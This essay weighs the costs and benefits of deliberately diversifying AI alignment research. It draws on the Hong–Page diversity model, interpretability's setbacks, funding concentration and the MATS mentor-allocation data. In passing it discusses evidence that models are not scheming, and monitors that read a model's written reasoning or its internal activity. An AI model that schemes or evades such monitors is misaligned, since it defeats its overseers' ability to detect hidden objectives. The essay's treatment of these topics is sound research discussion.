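# The costs of deliberately diversifying alignment research

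## What engineered diversity is for and what it can cost

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. *Alignment*, a web page about Anthropic's alignment team, divides the work into training models to be helpful, honest and harmless and testing whether they stay that way in a wide range of circumstances. Researchers pursue different research agendas, each with its own account of the problem and its own plan for solving it.

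Engineered diversity is variety in people, methods or research agendas that a funder or training programme creates on purpose. Variety can also arise without planning, when researchers disagree or come from different places. Funders who engineer diversity mostly fear a monoculture, a field whose members share so many assumptions and methods that they tend to make the same mistakes. Critics answer that variety has drawbacks that a field short of experienced people may be unable to cope with.

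### Why results come slowly

A team that wants a more capable model trains one, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that alignment researchers lack an equivalent test. Such a test would mean putting a possibly misaligned system where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happened. Researchers therefore measure proxies: a model's behaviour in staged situations, signals from inside the network, the results of deliberate attacks, and the success of a technique on weaker and safer models. Experts can reasonably disagree about what a good score on these proxies implies about a stronger model in real use.

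Other sciences recover from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson and Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on such later correction, since an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

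Some alignment questions get quick answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) deals with ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, so a researcher soon learns whether a fix lowers the score. The paper acknowledges that the scores are proxies for behaviour in deployment, that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Feedback is therefore slowest when people choose between entire research agendas.

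### Why a small field fears monoculture

Where tests are slow, a shared mistake can persist, and all the work that depends on it fails at once. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each offering evidence that a new model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose all ten assume the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers fail, and a reader who counted them as separate pieces of evidence is far too confident. This is an example of correlated failure, in which approaches fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The more their failures overlap, the less protection several teams provide. The example concerns research by AI agents, which share weights and training data, but the paper also lists human reviewers' shared biases and human researchers' shared methods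 as causes.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, is a recent case. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers found in 2023 that combinations of artificial neurons seemed to stand for concepts, and tens of millions of dollars in funding followed. By 2024 and 2025, different teams mapping the same model were getting different maps, and using the maps for tasks such as detecting lies generally worked no better than simpler methods. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how well two methods could spot harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that produce such maps, with linear probes, which look for one direction in a model's activity that marks one concept. The autoencoders did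 worse, and the team set aside fundamental research on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, 2025) reports that the team also gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim that year. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift by Anthropic's interpretability team.

It is hard to say whether a more varied field would have noticed the weakness sooner. DeepMind's researchers found it by testing their own favoured tool, and Lindsey says Anthropic changed course partly because of the growing need for present-day safety work. The underlying science is also still changing. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, collected reactions that ranged from calling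 it a historic breakthrough to calling it "fine". Still, teams at competing companies had relied on the same kind of decomposition for years, so the number of companies would have been a poor estimate of the number of independent approaches.

Funding is also concentrated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025, about 72 per cent of the $566 million given by all the listed funders. Its projection for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient out of roughly $1.85 billion, or a little over half. These figures are rough because they count some money twice, Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and AI companies' spending on their own researchers is left out. Different funders can also share a donor. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is paying $29 million of the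 $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, though a separate group of recommenders advises on those grants.

The researchers themselves may also be alike. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues of the part of the community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They found close-knit networks and a shared jargon, and saw in them a risk of monoculture. A forum post, *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, criticises similarity in methods. It says that newer groups such as Redwood Research and Anthropic differ from the older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but that the newer groups' approaches correlate with one another, partly because they all relate to current machine learning. *Navigating Epistemic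 Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) takes up a distinction that Messeri and Crockett drew in 2024 between a monoculture of knowers, in which people do science from the same standpoints, and a monoculture of knowing, in which they do it in the same way. A fellowship that recruits philosophers and economists and then teaches them all the same technique addresses only the monoculture of knowers.

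The case for diversity is that other approaches should be under way before the favoured one fails, because nobody knows which agenda will work, the decisive evidence may arrive too late to act on, and people who share an assumption are badly placed to notice it. The case for engineering it is that individual incentives work against diversity. A newcomer does well to join an agenda that already has mentors, code and a publication record, but if every newcomer does so, unfamiliar agendas stay empty however much the field would gain from having someone on them.

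### When agreement is a good sign

Researchers may also share an approach because it is the best one. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defended something close to this view in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). He said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano had come from "extremely different directions" and were now all working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He thought that newcomers begin with the general question of how to make an AI do what we want, and see the real obstacles only after following several plans until they fail. Wentworth had already met those obstacles in biology and economics. He thought that researchers' views converge more the longer they stay in the field.

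If he is right, a funder who promotes diversity pays able people to leave the agenda they judge most promising for one they believe in less. The answer may come from further work on an existing agenda, and the field would then reach it sooner by continuing that work.

Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Wentworth acknowledged that he had known MIRI's ideas since college and had attended its summer programme in 2019, though he added that plenty of people with the same exposure, including MIRI employees, had not ended up with his views. Veterans may also agree because people who never come to share the prevailing outlook leave. The convergence he described was also narrow, since he said in the same interview that Redwood Research and Anthropic were not even attempting the core problems. And even if three people settle on the same question, that doesn't determine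 how many different answers to it researchers should try.

### Plurality, diversity and insurance

In *Costs and Benefits of Diverse Plurality in Economics*, the philosophers Lari and Mäki (2024) distinguish plurality, the number of approaches, from diversity, how much the approaches differ. The word "diversity" is often used for both. Thirty teams refining one way of monitoring models would have high plurality and low diversity, and two teams with incompatible accounts of why models misbehave would have the reverse. A general call for "more approaches" doesn't specify which of these to fund.

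They also distinguish substitutes from complements. Substitutes are rival answers to the same question, so if one fails another can replace it, while complements answer different questions. The distinction doesn't depend on how similar the approaches are, since two complements can be very alike, and sometimes two substitutes can be too.

Diversity insures against the failure of one approach only if another can substitute for it. Lari and Mäki give the example of two economic models, one for competitive markets and one for monopolies. If the monopoly model fails, the other cannot replace it, because it does not describe monopolies. In alignment, developers now catch a good deal of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out, but Lindsey fears that this will work less well as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. A monitor that inspects the network's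 internal activity also checks whether the model is doing something it does not disclose. It is a substitute with a different weak point, because it does not need the model to write anything down. Research on how training shapes a model's character may be just as valuable, but it is a complement, because it could not do the monitor's job.

However, a substitute protects against a method's failure only if it doesn't fail for the same reason. How different the two must be depends on the risk. When sparse autoencoders gave disappointing results, researchers could still use linear probes for detection, so a modest difference in technique was enough. But both tools look for concepts as directions in a network's activity. If networks don't represent concepts that way, both tools could fail, and only an approach that doesn't rely on that assumption would be unaffected.

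### Four benefits and six costs

Insurance is one of four benefits in Lari and Mäki's scheme. Each requires its own kind of plurality and brings its own bill.

| Benefit | What it is | Plurality it needs | Costs it tends to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Knowledge of more sides of a problem | Diverse complements, and users able to combine them | Production, search, evaluation |
| Insurance | A fallback when one line of work fails | Substitutes that do not fail together | Production, some search and evaluation, authority if the rivalry shows |
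| Stimulation | Ideas that one approach borrows from another | Diverse approaches in contact, rival or not | Search, evaluation, interaction |
| Reliability through criticism | Errors that rivals find in each other's work | Diverse substitutes in active debate | All kinds |

The scheme is a conceptual map drawn for economics, with no measurements behind it, and it covers theories and methods, leaving social and demographic variety aside. The authors expect it to transfer to other sciences with suitable changes. The six costs translate readily enough:

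- Production costs are the time, effort and equipment that go into creating and refining an approach. A team that starts a new mathematical theory of agency must build its own concepts and tests, where a team extending a standard evaluation can reuse last year's code.
- Search costs arise in finding approaches and people worth working with or arguing against. A grantmaker who wants a neuroscientist with something useful to say about deceptive models may have to read a hundred applications to find one.
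- Evaluation costs arise in judging what the search turns up. A panel that can rank twenty interpretability proposals has no common scale for comparing one of them with a proposal from legal theory.
- Interaction costs are the price of explaining, criticising and combining work across approaches. An economist and a machine-learning engineer may talk for weeks before they notice that they mean different things by "agent".
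- Authority costs are losses of credibility, together with the effort of winning it back. A public quarrel among alignment researchers about whether current models scheme hands a reluctant legislator a reason to ignore them all.
- Opportunity costs are the benefits of whatever one gave up. The salary that supports an untested agenda is a salary that a team with a working monitor cannot offer.

Costs rise with the number of approaches and with how much they differ, and they rise further when the approaches interact. Supporting rival approaches that don't interact costs fairly little. Mutual criticism, which advocates of diversity often value most, is probably the most costly of the four benefits.

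Lari and Mäki stress that uniformity also has opportunity costs. A field that puts everything into one efficient method keeps its economies of scale, easy communication and routine quality control, but forgoes the insurance, criticism and new ideas that other methods would have supplied. Most costs of diversity are direct and fairly certain, while its benefits are indirect and uncertain, so informal comparisons will tend to favour the status quo. The people who bear the costs may also differ from those who benefit. A researcher who spends four years on an unfashionable agenda, for example, bears much of the cost of insuring the whole field.

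### Growth without diversification

A field can grow without becoming more varied, and people often blame diversity for problems caused by growth. Suppose a training programme has 20 mentors and 100 places, all on one agenda. If it doubles the places but keeps the same mentors, each mentor has ten students instead of five, so supervision gets thinner although the programme is no more diverse. If it instead keeps its 100 places and moves 20 of them to a new agenda that only one mentor understands, that mentor has 20 students and the other 19 share 80, though the programme-wide ratio is still five to one. Dilution here means the loss of quality when a fixed supply of able people, mentors or money is spread over more agendas, so only the second case is an example of it.

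Lari and Mäki make the same distinction for economics. New research will happen anyway, and the dispute is over whether to direct it towards work similar to what already exists or towards something different. The fair comparison holds budget and headcount fixed and changes only how they are spread across agendas. Funders still face this choice when they have more money. By Manifund's figures, the listed funders' giving will more than triple between 2025 and 2026, but each extra dollar spent on an unfamiliar agenda could have gone to an established one.

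### The four objections

Dilution comes first because alignment has too few people who can teach the skills of early-stage research, and money cannot quickly produce more. Wentworth described these skills as ones that people can barely put into words and that newcomers learn by working closely with someone who has them. If the existing teachers are spread over many agendas, each agenda may end up with too few competent people to finish anything or to criticise each other's drafts. When an understaffed agenda then fails, nobody learns whether the idea was bad or the team was too small.

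A funder who rewards difference for its own sake also risks paying for weak agendas. Experienced researchers have already considered and rejected many of the neglected ideas, sometimes out of habit but often for good reasons, and favoring novelty attracts proposals to pursue them. Slow feedback is the main argument for keeping several approaches going, but it also increases this risk, because a hopeless approach can continue for years without being clearly refuted.

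The objection to including outsiders, researchers whose training and contacts lie outside the alignment community, is that they may lack the power to change the field. They can challenge assumptions they don't share, but criticism works only if the people criticized have to consider it, and a few companies and funders make the important decisions. If newcomers can't affect the questions, the methods or those decisions, their inclusion is token. The field spends time and effort communicating across backgrounds, the newcomers lose time they could have spent in their own disciplines, and the insiders gain a reputation for openness that makes the next critic easier to dismiss.

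Finally, research agendas may differ in label, team or topic but share the assumptions that could fail. Programmes find applicants through the same networks, give them the same reading and ask the same reviewers to judge them, and their fellows may well run experiments on the same few AI models. Ten agendas produced this way can all miss the same problem. That could be worse than open uniformity, because people who know they have made a single bet may stay cautious, whereas the same reassuring result from ten apparently independent teams looks like strong confirmation. Programmes could recruit outside these networks, but insiders find such recruits harder to evaluate and easier to ignore, and the recruits need more of the mentors' time.

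## Can variety make up for lower ability? The Hong–Page model

The dilution objection assumes that a field loses something when it takes on a less able researcher because that person thinks differently. The social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument that the field may gain overall. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem. All score between 60 and 90 per cent, so all are competent. The organisation can hire either the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants chosen at random. Hong and Page describe conditions under which the random group does better, and they sum up the finding as "diversity trumps ability".

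In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues list appeals to the slogan in debates about science education, tuberculosis programmes and the US armed forces. Hong and Page themselves modelled only functional diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem and look for solutions. They cautioned that groups of people with different social identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

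### The ring and the two teams

The problem in the simulation is a ring of 2,000 points. Each point has a random value between 0 and 100, independent of its neighbours' values, which represents how good a solution is. The "problem solvers" are simple rules that search for points with high values.

Each rule is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible rules. A solver checks the point that is its first step length ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then tries the second length from its current point, then the third, then the first again, and stops when none of the three leads to a higher point. Hong and Page illustrate this with the rule (1, 4, 11) on a smaller ring of 200 points. A solver starting at point 194 first checks 195, which is lower, so it stays where it is. It then checks 198, which is higher, and moves there.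 Next it checks point 9, which is eleven steps past 198 because the ring closes at 200. If that is higher too, the solver moves there and then checks point 10.

A solver's score is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starts. Hong and Page ranked the 1,320 rules by score. Their "best" team consisted of the ten top-ranked rules, and their "random" team of ten rules chosen at random. In each team, the first solver searches until it is stuck, the second continues from there, and they keep taking turns in order until none of the ten can find a higher value. The team's score is again the average over all starts.

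In one representative run, the members of the best team averaged 87.1 when they worked alone, and the members of the random team averaged 85.6. But when the members of each team worked together, the random team scored 94.7 and the best team 93.2. Averages over 50 runs show the same pattern. Diversity in the table is the share of places in which two members' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in the team.

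| Team size | Longest step | Score, best team | Score, random team | Diversity, best team | Diversity, random team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random team wins because a team gets stuck only at a point where every member is stuck. The rules that score highest on a given ring tend to contain the same useful steps, so they get stuck at the same points. A random team has a wider variety of step lengths, so at least one member can usually continue. When the teams grow to 20 members, the best team includes more varied rules and the performance gap roughly halves.

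In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes this benefit to the way tools combine. He distinguishes it from the "portfolio effects" of spreading one's bets, which are the insurance that funders usually have in mind. In the simulation, each solver starts from the point the last one reached, so ten research groups that never read each other's work would get none of this gain, even if their methods differed completely.

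The random team also gave up very little ability to get its variety. The worst of the 1,320 rules scored 84.3 and the best 87.3, so the worst solver was about 97 per cent as good as the best. Critics who worry about dilution have a much larger gap in mind, between people who can do alignment research and people who can't yet.

### A theorem about copies

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. It assumes that no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, for every solution short of the best at least one solver can find an improvement, and one solver is the best on average. Under these conditions, there are team sizes at which a randomly drawn team will beat an equally large team of the top scorers from a larger random draw.

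*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example in which adding a weaker solver helps more than adding copies of the stronger one. Take four solutions, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can get from *a* to *b* and from *c* to *d*, but gets stuck at *b*. Another can get only from *b* to *c*. Averaged over the four starting points, the first scores 0.75 alone and the second about 0.69. Together they always reach *d*, because the weaker solver can make the one move that the stronger one can't. A group made up only of copies of the stronger solver will get stuck at *b* if it starts at *a*, however many copies there are.

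The proof depends on having copies of the same solvers. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains why with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six. Keeping the fifty best results from 10,000 throws produces a team of fifty copies of the best solver. The first team does better because it contains that solver and the other five. Thompson concludes that the theorem is trivial, and that it is useless for hiring because an employer with six applicants cannot choose fifty people.

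Thompson also found a mistake in Hong and Page's proof. Their formal condition requires only that, for each solution short of the best, some solver moves away from it, and that move can be to an equally good solution. Thompson's counterexample has four solutions worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. Her three solvers meet every condition, yet a team of all three can get stuck among the tied solutions and never reach the best. Ruling out ties repairs the proof. Romaniega proves a similar theorem, without copies of solvers, in which ability beats diversity. He still counts diversity as one thing that helps groups reach the truth.

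Defenders of the result have answered both points. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and thinks she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. Grim and colleagues regard adding the missing condition as a minor repair and the simulation as the real evidence. Conor Mayo-Wilson defends the modest reading that Hong and Page refuted the idea that the best individuals always make the best team. That idea holds for a track relay, where the coach should pick the fastest runners, but not for basketball.

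In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) argue that the Hong–Page proof is valid but establishes only that diversity can beat ability when the numbers are large enough. This modest claim survives the criticism of the model, but it offers little help to a funder, because it doesn't show what will happen when a programme with thirty places turns down a strong applicant for an unusual one.

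### Randomness or coverage

Thompson reran the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but she disputed their explanation. She reasoned that if diversity caused the random team's success, the most diverse possible team should do even better. She built such teams using Hong and Page's own measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve an algorithm, and Thompson thought the simulation was another example of this. Kuehn is otherwise hostile to her paper but considers its discussion of randomisation valuable.

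Grim and colleagues trace her finding to a flaw in the measure. It compares two lists place by place, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues instead chose teams whose lists covered as many different step lengths as possible, those teams clearly beat the random ones. Coverage therefore explains the result better than randomness does. Funders could easily make a similar mistake by counting two agendas as different when they apply the same few tools in another order.

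But coverage was very easy to achieve in this simulation because there were only twelve step lengths. A random rule has a three in four chance of leaving out any particular one, so the chance that ten random rules all leave it out is under 6 per cent (0.75 to the tenth power). Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half of their runs the random team had all twelve. Such a team tries every step length that anyone in the pool could try. Alignment researchers can't list the possible approaches to their problem, and ten people chosen at random would cover only a small part of them.

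### Problems on which experts win

Grim and colleagues reproduced the original result before showing its limits. With teams of nine on 1,000 random rings, the team of best solvers averaged 92.53 and the random team 94.82, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. On one ring, the rules of all nine best solvers contained the steps 4 and 12. On the next two rings, neither number appeared in any of the top nine rules. Because the values are random, a rule that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on a new one. Hong and Page's "best" solvers were therefore lucky rather than expert, since an expert can be expected to do well on the next question too.

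To allow for expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring. They assigned random values only to scattered points and joined these with straight lines, so that neighbouring points had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the assigned points. The random team won up to a factor of about 4. Beyond that the best team won by small margins, such as 0.760 to 0.756 at a factor of 6. On smoothed rings, a solver's score on one ring helped to predict its score on another. The successful rules nearly always combined a step of 1, which climbs a slope without overshooting, with a long step that can cross a valley.

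The advantage of expertise depended on other settings as well:

- With more step lengths to draw on, random teams recovered. At a smoothing factor of 8 they pulled ahead again once steps could be as long as 24, and roughly the same ratio of three to one held at other factors.
- Random teams gained when all members searched at once and everyone continued from the best point found, instead of taking turns.
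- Small teams did relatively better with the top scorers, and large teams with random members.
- Teams that mixed top scorers with random members were in many respects better than either pure kind.

The philosophers Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski agree that a random ring has no structure for a more able solver to exploit. In *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving* (2021), they therefore added a "stairway" to it, a rising series of values that a solver can climb only with the right combination of steps. When the stairway required few different steps, small teams of high scorers did better than small random teams. When it required many, large random teams did slightly better than large teams of high scorers. The original simulation could not show this trade-off between ability and diversity.

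In their 2022 paper, Reijula and Kuorikoski also tested an earlier model by Hong and Page, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and each tool reverses some of them. Once they varied the starting point and the order of the tools, high-ability and random teams did about equally well. This is partly because using a tool twice undoes its effect, so a solver with four tools can reach only 2⁴ = 16 solutions from any start, and one more tool adds few new ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski think diversity may well beat ability in many situations, but that showing this will take better models and preferably experiments with people.

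### When errors cancel

Sometimes a group has to estimate a number instead of searching for a solution, such as the chance that a monitor will miss an act of sabotage. Page uses an identity for such cases that he calls the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

squared error of the group average = average squared individual error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared difference between the individual estimates and the group's average. The identity follows from writing each person's error as the difference between their estimate and the group average plus the difference between the group average and the truth. Squaring that sum and averaging over the group eliminates the cross term, because deviations from an average add up to zero.

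Suppose the true value is 100 and two people estimate 90 and 95. Their average is 92.5, which misses by 7.5, so the squared error is 56.25. The table shows what happens when a third person joins them.

| Estimates | Group average | Average squared individual error | Diversity | Squared group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 95 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 6.25 | 56.25 |
| 90, 95, 60 | 81.7 | 575 | 238.9 | 336.1 |
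| 90, 95, 115 | 100 | 116.7 | 116.7 | 0 |
| 90, 95, 140 | 108.3 | 575 | 505.6 | 69.4 |

Adding the estimate of 60 multiplies diversity by 38 and makes the group's squared error six times as large. Adding 115 reduces the error to zero, although 115 is further from the truth than either original estimate and adds only half as much diversity as 60 does. Both original members guessed too low, so a newcomer who guesses too high offsets their error, while one who guesses even lower adds to it. Any third estimate between 92.5 and 137.5 improves the group, which means a newcomer's guess can be too high by anything less than 37.5 but too low only by less than 7.5.

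Because diversity is subtracted in the identity, more of it means less error if the average individual error stays the same. This is the case for the newcomers at 60 and 140, who are equally far from the truth. But a newcomer usually changes both terms, so more diversity doesn't always mean less error. Romaniega points out that ability and diversity play unequal roles here. If everyone is exactly right, the group is too, but no amount of diversity guarantees that the group will be right.

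If most alignment researchers are too optimistic about their monitors, a less accurate pessimist would improve their joint estimate, and a highly original optimist would make it worse. A funder can see that an applicant disagrees with the field, but can't tell whether the field's estimate is too high or too low without already knowing the answer. The identity also applies only to things that can be averaged, such as a panel's forecasts, and not to research agendas.

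### What kind of problem alignment resembles

Experts have the advantage when success on one problem carries over to the next, as it does in parts of alignment research. Where benchmarks give quick feedback, experience with training and evaluation should transfer, so filling places with less skilled people for the sake of variety sacrifices useful expertise. The choice between whole agendas looks more like the random ring, because no agenda has yet solved the problem and so no one has a record of choosing successful ones. Reijula's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* reached a compatible result with another model, in which diversity helped only on sufficiently difficult problems.

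However, even on the random ring, solvers can tell immediately and without error whether a new point is higher, which alignment researchers cannot do. Romaniega lists among the model's assumptions that all solvers assign the same value to any given solution. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* observes that real scientists apply different but legitimate standards to the same work, which such models have so far neglected. Alignment researchers also judge the same proxy results differently, so one may regard another's progress as a step backwards, and the relay breaks down if they do.

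In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) had teams of language models each produce several answers to a task, from which a selector chose one. In their model, the result depends on the selector's skill, which runs from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always finding the best answer. Suppose a uniform team reliably produces work worth 80, while a diverse team's answers average 70 but its best is typically worth 95. The diverse team does better only if the selector's skill exceeds (80 − 70) / (95 − 70), or 0.4.

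In their experiment on 42 tasks, a diverse team whose answers went to a panel of AI judges won 81 per cent of comparisons with a single model. A team of identical models won 51 per cent. When another model blended the diverse team's answers into one, the team won only 18 per cent. Judges who had taken no part in the selection found much smaller effects in the same direction. Choosing the best of a few written answers is far easier than choosing among research agendas that may take years to show results, so these percentages don't apply to funding decisions. The threshold probably still applies, and a funder whose reviewers can barely tell good unfamiliar work from bad is likely to be below it.

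Hong and Page's solvers also start fully trained and share their findings effortlessly. The model leaves out the time mentors spend on newcomers, which is the scarce resource in the dilution objection. Hong and Page acknowledge that it ignores communication and learning, and suggest that firms may want people who picture a problem in the same way but search for solutions differently. *Paradox of diversity* describes a more general tension, in which the differences that supply new combinations of ideas also make it harder to communicate and coordinate. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that teams of AI systems would have fewer of these difficulties, but human researchers still face all of them.

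So the model counters only a weak version of the dilution objection. It is a good reason not to fill every place by rank when all the applicants are competent, are close in ability, and will build on each other's work, but it doesn't justify accepting far less able people or spreading mentors over more agendas than they can supervise. The success of mixed teams suggests a compromise in which most places go to the strongest applicants and a few to competent people with methods nobody else has.

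Experiments could show how far this applies to alignment. One could train several models to hide known flaws, give them all to the same researchers to investigate, and check whether those who succeed with the first model also succeed with later ones. If they do, expertise transfers and ranking people makes sense. One could then compare teams of top scorers, teams drawn by lot from everyone above a minimum standard, and mixed teams, all with the same budget, including time spent teaching and explaining. The experimenters should also record which flaws each person missed, because a newcomer who misses the same ones as everyone else adds no protection. For whole research agendas, funders could publish their initial ratings and later check whether these predicted results better than a lottery. The experiments with planted flaws would be biased towards familiar failures, because somebody already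 knew how to create each flaw. They would therefore reveal least about unfamiliar failures, for which the field most needs new ideas.

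## Spreading mentors across agendas: the MATS programme

People who want to do alignment research usually need a teacher, unlike the solvers in the Hong–Page model. Many find one through MATS, a non-profit that began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme. It pays trainees to spend ten to twelve weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor, mostly in Berkeley or London. MATS has published how it chooses mentors and divides trainees among them, which makes it the best-documented case of a programme spreading scarce mentors across many agendas.

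### How trainees find mentors

Each "stream" at MATS consists of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and related streams form a track. The cohort starting in January 2027 has seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Applicants first submit a general application. Those who get through apply to individual streams, but applicants to the empirical track must first take tests of coding and research judgement. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, often after an interview or a work test, and the final matching takes both sides' preferences into account.

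The latest cohort size comes from MATS's *Summer 2026*, which announced 120 trainees and 100 mentors, the largest round up to then. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) report 60 trainees and 15 mentors in summer 2023. The autumn 2026 cohort finished on 4 December and, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, was the first with tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations.

| Cohort | Trainees | Mentors | Trainees per mentor |
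|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 to 23 | about 3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of trainees. The ratio of mentors to trainees exaggerates the improvement, because mentors in the big streams often supervise a project together, and a mentor who joins a weekly meeting counts the same as one who reads every draft. Hours of contact would be a better measure. In winter 2023–24 the median trainee reported two hours a week with a mentor, and the average was three. MATS now tells trainees to expect at least one hour. The Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, often gives two or three. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and tells applicants that he will not debug their code.

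### A portfolio of mentors

In its report on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS says it aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that might contribute to safety even if some agendas fail or turn out to need others. It adds that the value of another mentor depends on who is already in the programme.

A programme that scores mentors one at a time and takes the highest scorers can end up with a poor set, because a mentor's value depends on who else is chosen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme already has a mentor whose agenda will work if a certain theory of neural networks is true and fail otherwise, and that the theory has a 30 per cent chance of being true. A second mentor whose agenda depends on the same theory adds no insurance, however good they are, because both agendas fail if the theory is false. A third mentor's agenda has only a 20 per cent chance of working, but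 that chance doesn't depend on the theory. Adding the third mentor raises the chance that at least one agenda works from 30 to 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). Mentors can also complement each other. Someone who builds tests for the first mentor's methods might achieve little alone but a great deal in the same cohort.

MATS does not try to calculate these interactions. Its staff ask how much an agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts think of it, whether it could start a new paradigm if the field needed one, and what the mentor would do otherwise. They also consider the effect on the whole field. A cohort of about 60 was large relative to the roughly 500 technical researchers MATS then counted, so a lopsided cohort could change what the field works on.

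In the winter 2023–24 cohort, interpretability featured in 52 per cent of the final presentations, and its mechanistic branch, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, featured in 37 per cent. MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and decided to reduce its share. It planned to add more work on evaluations, scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check) and control, which tries to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. It also decided to set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

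MATS has described how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. Eighty-seven people applied and together asked for 223 trainees, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisors scored the applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own fields, and the median applicant had four reviewers. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone with an average of 7 or more. It then took some of those between 5 and 7 to diversify the research, partly to correct for biases it suspected among the advisors. In neglected areas it paid special attention to the specialists' scores. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, mentions a "research diversity metric" in the comments on his *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), but in the published procedure staff make these choices by judgement, without a formula.

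The results by track were as follows. "Agency" covers theoretical work on agents, including how they cooperate and how one could learn another's values.

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted | Share accepted | Trainees | Trainees per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
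| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. But each accepted interpretability mentor received more trainees than mentors in any other track, so the field made up 18 per cent of mentors and 23 per cent of trainees. Counting mentors or agendas makes a programme look more varied than counting the people doing the work.

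Interpretability's share had fallen a long way a year after the lopsided cohort, although one figure is a percentage of talks and the other a percentage of trainees, so they aren't exactly comparable. MATS decided to diversify in 2024, before Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its main aim in 2025. The decision looks good in hindsight, but MATS gave balance as its reason and did not predict that the methods would disappoint. Many of the places went to evaluations and control, which were already established, so MATS was diversifying among known agendas more than searching for new ones.

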